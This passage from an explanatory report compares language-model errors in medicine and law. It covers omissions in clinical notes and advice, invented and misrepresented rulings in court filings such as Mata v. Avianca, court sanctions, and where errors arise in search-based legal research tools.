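This reverses the result for clinical notes, where omissions were less likely to be serious. The tasks differ in what a model can omit. Most sentences in a consultation matter little to the patient's care, so most of what a note leaves out is minor. But on Wu's list, an omission counts as harmful only if experts thought the patient needed the action.

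Much of the 76.6% also comes from the list itself. When Wu and colleagues simulated a system that chose its recommendations at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions, only about 13 percentage points below the figure for the real models. The program that scored the answers also often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which the team suggests both models and doctors may treat as outside the scope of such a consultation.

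The study shows that an answer can do harm without saying anything false. A reference system that only reassured the patient led to severe harm in about 29% of cases, compared with about 22% for the worst language model and 9% for the best.

Wu and colleagues don't report fabrications separately, and a recommendation can be harmful without containing one. In one of their examples, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. The stronger of two answers was to cancel the next dose and refer her to an allergist. The weaker was to give the dose more slowly, with protective medication. That answer contained no invented drug, guideline or symptom, but following its advice could have put the patient in danger.

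In a 2026 revision covering newer models, the team again describes the potential harm as "dominated by errors of omission". They also found that omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models than in stronger ones. That share may therefore fall as models improve, though comparing models at one point in time can't establish this.

*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omission than from commission in all six models it tested. The lowest average score for omission was 0.79, and the highest for commission was 0.61. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.09 for commission but 1.13 for omission, so a model that rarely gives harmful advice can still leave out important information. Claude Opus assigned the scores, but it was also one of the six models tested and received the lowest omission score. The result for GPT-5.2 was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08) in the preregistered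 analysis.

### Tasks with few omissions

In some clinical tasks, wrong entries outnumber omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used both video and sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe made 46 errors in 2,160 pieces of information, including 36 wrong entries and 10 omissions. A medication history has a fairly fixed set of items, such as the name, strength and dose of each drug, so omissions are easier to prevent than in a free-form note.

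Most of the wrong entries resembled retrieval errors in their content. The scribe recorded nine incorrect dates of birth, and it replaced one real combination drug (dutasteride with tamsulosin) with another (solifenacin with tamsulosin). It also recorded a patient's allergy to prawns as no known allergies. The published breakdown sorts the mistakes by kind and doesn't rate their likely harm. But a wrong drug or a missing allergy could hurt a patient, and a model can make either mistake without inventing something that doesn't exist.

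When a model summarises longer documents, omissions are again the most common error. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians evaluated summaries of 30 hospital discharge letters, and missing information was the most frequent problem in every section. Hallucinations were most common in the medication section, where the clinicians also agreed least about whether the content was correct. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians, over all questions about layout and content, was only 0.36. The clinicians didn't grade harm, but their disagreement is a reason for some caution about studies in which a single doctor decides what counts as an error.

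### Severity, frequency and correction

The 2024 preprint by Asgari and colleagues scores an error's risk from 1 to 5, using a matrix of severity and frequency based on safety standards for medical devices. An error that could kill one patient but occurs in fewer than 1% of notes scores 2, below the 3 given to an error that causes only inconvenience but occurs in more than 90% of notes.

Risk also depends on whether someone corrects the error, and the grades in both studies of notes describe what could happen if nobody does. A doctor can notice an invented referral by reading the note, but can notice an omission only by remembering what the note left out. Omissions may therefore go uncorrected after review more often than inventions and make up a larger part of the harm that reaches patients, though neither study measured this.

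Taylor and colleagues report that physicians left 143 of the 960 notes with editing data (14.9%) completely unchanged. In the quality review, 5.3% of notes contained an error rated 4 or 5. If physicians left these notes unchanged as often as any others, about 8 notes in 1,000 would enter the record with a serious error and no edits. The real figure could be lower, because physicians who notice a serious error will probably fix it. However, the total number of notes entering the record with a serious error could be higher, because a physician can edit one part of a note and miss the error in another.

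## Court filings: invented cases, false quotations and misread rulings

Courts respond to errors in legal filings with warnings, fines and suspensions. These decisions don't depend on the ERRORQUAKE scale, but they are an imperfect measure of severity because the penalty depends heavily on what the lawyer does once someone has noticed the error. Invented rulings are the most common kind of error in these decisions, but they are also the easiest kind to prove. The decisions therefore show that judges take fabrications seriously, but not that fabrications are the worst errors language models make in law.

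### The invented rulings in Mata v. Avianca

In the standard example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for rulings that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. ChatGPT first gave a general argument without citing any cases. When he told it to provide case law, and then to show him more cases, it made them up.

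In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* that six rulings cited in a filing did not exist. The best known, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and becomes another man's claim that the airline kept him off an overbooked flight. Its case number and its page in the law reports belong to two other cases.

The text of *Varghese* cites further rulings that don't exist. It uses the name of a real 1996 Supreme Court case, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, for a supposed appeals court ruling from 2008. It also cites real rulings, with the right names and numbers, for statements they don't contain.

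Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. The chatbot answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of US law. Castel imposed a joint $5,000 fine on Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the filing. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

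### What the database of court decisions counts

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of such decisions from around the world. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, with a few exceptions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. In July 2025, MPR News (2025) reported 206 entries. The list had 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from the same month, gives a count of 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026.

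Most of the growth in the list probably comes from more people using these tools, and from courts and Charlotin noticing more of the results, rather than from models becoming ten times worse. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight successive ChatGPT models 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations fell from around 25% in GPT-3.5 to 1.23% in a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones.

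The percentages also combine two kinds of error. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases. Some citations in the second group may refer to real cases but give the wrong number, which is a retrieval error.

Charlotin's labels give both the type of error and the material affected, as in "Fabricated Case Law", "False Quotes" and "Misrepresented Case Law". Not every entry is a factual error by a model. One early entry under "Fabricated Exhibits or Submissions" concerns a Brazilian lawyer who attached a fable he had written with ChatGPT.

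The database's main page doesn't give the share of each label. In *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026), Jukka Ruohonen analysed 719 entries and found that fabricated citations were the most common. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent, but he doesn't give percentages.

A single entry can contain many errors. For *Mata*, Charlotin lists 10 fabricated cases, 1 false quotation and 7 misrepresented cases, so only 56% of the errors in the most famous fabrication case are invented rulings. The judge's opinion suggests that Charlotin also counted errors inside *Varghese*, one of the six invented rulings in the filing. The other four invented rulings are cited only inside *Varghese*, and the false quotation and the seven misrepresented cases also seem to come from there.

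### Which errors reach the record

A simple search exposes an invented ruling, but noticing that a real ruling has been misdescribed requires reading it. Liu and colleagues described five kinds of citation error and tested whether AI systems could find them. They planted errors in excerpts from court briefs written before 2022, which were unlikely to contain AI text, and added 300 AI-written summaries of rulings. The last column gives the results for GPT-5 with access to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of rulings.

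| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | *Graham v. Nyquist*, cited in Nevada by a plaintiff without a lawyer | Looking up the citation | Over 80% |
| Name and number of different cases | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, with the number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Looking up the number | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | Reading the page | 53% |
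| False quotation | Words about bad-faith litigation that are not in *Chambers v. NASCO* | Searching the ruling's text | 95% |
| Misrepresented ruling | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on defamation that it doesn't contain | Reading and understanding the ruling | 83% |

Software that can read a ruling as quickly as look it up can detect misrepresentations almost as easily as invented cases. The result for page numbers was poor because free copies of rulings often lack them. The 83% figure overstates GPT-5's ability because 258 of the 300 AI-written summaries were wrong, and a checker that flagged every summary would have done well on them. Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error. Weaker models found only about half of the false quotations and misrepresentations.

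People have limited time to check citations, so the difference in effort between spotting an invented case and spotting a misdescribed one can greatly distort the record. Suppose 100 filings cite an invented case and 300 misdescribe a real one, and courts notice 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. The record would then contain 60 fabrications and 30 misrepresentations, so fabrications would make up two thirds of the recorded errors but only a quarter of the actual ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but Charlotin told NPR, in a story that MPR News carried, that he suspects there are many more cases than he has found.

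Some misrepresentations of real cases are probably documented only because an invented case made someone suspicious. Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cited cases and that the few they did find didn't support Mata's argument. If every case in the filing had been real, the lawyers might still have noticed the misrepresentations, but the judge would have had little reason to check each citation inside *Varghese*.

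The record also leaves out most mild errors, because courts rarely write decisions about mistakes as small as a page number that is off by three. The record is therefore not evidence against Wang's finding that law had the lightest severity tail of the eight subjects studied.

Even when a case is invented, a failed search doesn't always reveal it. Schwartz looked for *Varghese* before the court sanctioned him and couldn't find it, but says he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. The judge didn't accept this as an excuse, though some real cases are missing from free databases. In Liu's test, CourtListener returned nothing for 132 genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. In Canada, where one free database covers nearly all recent rulings, a tribunal could reasonably say that checking a case takes only a simple search.

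False quotations show that the kind of error can reveal little about its severity. Liu and colleagues created false quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, so that a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". The new wording is invented but keeps the original meaning. On the ERRORQUAKE scale, a strict rater could score this 3.5, as a confident invention in one part of the answer, while a lenient rater could score it 0.5, as a slip that misleads nobody. An invented sentence that reversed the ruling would be the same kind of error but would do far more damage.

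### What sanctions measure

Ruohonen found that about 28% of the 719 incidents led to warnings and 19% to fines, but he didn't break these down by kind of error. Individual decisions show why such a breakdown would be hard to interpret. The table includes two older cases that didn't involve AI, which Castel cites as examples of lawyers misusing real rulings.

| Decision | Error | Circumstances | Response |
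|---|---|---|---|
| *Nash* (Western Australia, 2023) | Invented authorities | No lawyer | Appeal dismissed for lack of merit, no fine |
| *Mata* (New York, 2023) | Invented and misdescribed rulings | Lawyers defended them for weeks | $5,000 and letters |
| *Couvrette* (Oregon, 2025–2026) | Invented rulings | Deleted the rulings but kept the claims based on them | $110,204 |
| *SASC* (Ohio, 2024) | No page references | – | Warning that the court would disregard such citations |
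| *Fernandez* (New York, 2013) | Quotation cut so that it changed the ruling | – | Admonished, no sanction |
| *Salameh* (New York, 1993) | Only supporting ruling had been vacated on appeal | Lawyer didn't disclose this | Admonished, no sanction |

Invented rulings led to anything from no fine to $110,204, so the kind of error doesn't determine the penalty. The Oregon figure may also include the other side's legal fees, which depend on the length of the dispute. Courts may be more lenient when the ruling is real, as the two admonitions suggest, but two cases that a judge picked to illustrate a point can't establish this. Both also date from before courts had to deal with such errors in large numbers.

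Judges often say they are punishing what lawyers did after the faulty filing. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. He based his finding of bad faith on false and misleading statements, including one lawyer's claim to be on vacation when he wasn't. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), as Vaquill quotes the order, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and barred them from practising before it for six months. It said they might have received lighter sanctions if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct their filing.

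The possible penalties also depend on who made the error. By Vaquill's count, people without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries (59%), and a court can't suspend someone who has no licence to practise. Even among the 587 entries involving lawyers, only 116 record a professional sanction.

The legal rules also treat the kinds of error differently. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its claims are supported by existing law or by a reasonable argument for changing it. Castel notes that an incorrect statement of law doesn't by itself break this rule, but that a fake opinion isn't existing law. If invented cases bring heavier sanctions, the wording of the rule will be part of the reason. Wang's result has the same problem, since the wording of his severity scale may partly explain it.

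Courts have good reasons to treat invented rulings as serious. Castel lists the time the opponent and the court lose, the real arguments the client's lawyer never made, and the harm to judges whose names appear on fake opinions. Most of these harms occur even if nobody is fooled. A misread ruling, by contrast, does the most harm when nobody notices and a judge relies on it. Liu and colleagues consider misrepresentation the error most likely to distort the outcome of a case. That is plausible, but neither they nor the court records measure how often it happens.

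### Legal research tools with document search

A legal research tool that searches a database of real rulings should invent fewer rulings than a model without search. Magesh and colleagues tested three such tools, and GPT-4 without search, in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption.

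The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted false and misgrounded answers as hallucinated, and counted answers as incomplete if the tool declined, missed the question or gave no sources. A fourth person, who saw only the written instructions, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them (kappa 0.77). The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

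| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But Ask Practical Law AI did so largely because it often didn't answer, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so it had more chances to make at least one mistake. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't measure how often a lawyer would encounter an error in ordinary work.

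The published examples suggest that search mostly replaces invented rulings with misread ones. Magesh and colleagues list 20 hallucinations by the three tools, and none contains an invented case. In 19, the tool misstated a real ruling, law or article. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, and described a Nebraska court as reversing the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. In the remaining example, the tool invented a paragraph and attributed it to the federal bankruptcy rules.

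These examples aren't a random sample, and the study gives no separate rates for invented and misgrounded content. It also assessed sources only for answers that were otherwise correct, so a false claim with an unsuitable source counted as incorrect rather than misgrounded. Any published rate of misgrounded answers would therefore have been too low. Search doesn't rule out invention completely either. Magesh and colleagues mention a report from 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

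Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that it wrote the text first and added sources afterwards, leaving out any that the database marked as no longer valid. If so, this design made errors harder to check, because it removed the citation that would have shown the reader that the claim was outdated.

The tools have changed since 2024, but *Commit or Abstain?* still cites these rates in October 2026. Recent court cases show that the problem persists, but they don't show how common it is. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted legal publishers. In October, a federal court reviewed filings by someone who had taken legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

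### Where errors arise in a search-based system

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the step that causes them. A typical system cuts documents into passages, searches for relevant ones, ranks the results again and passes the best to the language model, which writes the answer. The taxonomy has 16 types of error across these four steps. The table uses it to classify four failures from the legal test. The classifications are approximate because outsiders can't see exactly which passages a commercial tool gave its model.

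| Failure | Probable step and type |
|---|---|
| Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept | Search: semantic drift |
| Westlaw's tool reversed the ruling in *Robers* | Writing: misinterpretation |
| Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules | Writing: fabricated content, or misinterpretation of a 1996 ruling that the search had found |
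| Lexis+ AI presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as valid and cited the ruling that overturned it | Writing: misinterpretation |

The tools failed at different steps. Magesh and colleagues judged that poor search results contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of those by Westlaw's tool. Mistakes in reasoning about the documents contributed to 28% of hallucinations by Lexis+ AI and 61% by Westlaw's tool. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more, as Westlaw's tool often found the right documents but misread them.

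Outdated law doesn't fit well into the general taxonomy. If the search finds only an overruled case and the model summarises it correctly, every step has worked as designed, but the answer is still wrong. Magesh and colleagues put this in a separate category, "inapplicable authority", which also includes rulings from the wrong court or under the wrong statute. It contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinations, depending on the tool. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, proposes making whether the cited authority applies the main test of a legal answer. It argues that a real citation isn't enough, because a dissent, a lower court's ruling and a statute in force support different kinds of claim.

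According to Leung and colleagues, a model that doesn't receive the relevant passage may give an incomplete answer, decline to answer or invent something. A model may also invent something when the documents can answer the question. In one of their examples, a system summarising a patient's medical history added Parkinson's disease, although the patient had been generally healthy before the current illness. An invented statement in a search-based answer may therefore come from a failed search or from an error the model made while writing the answer.
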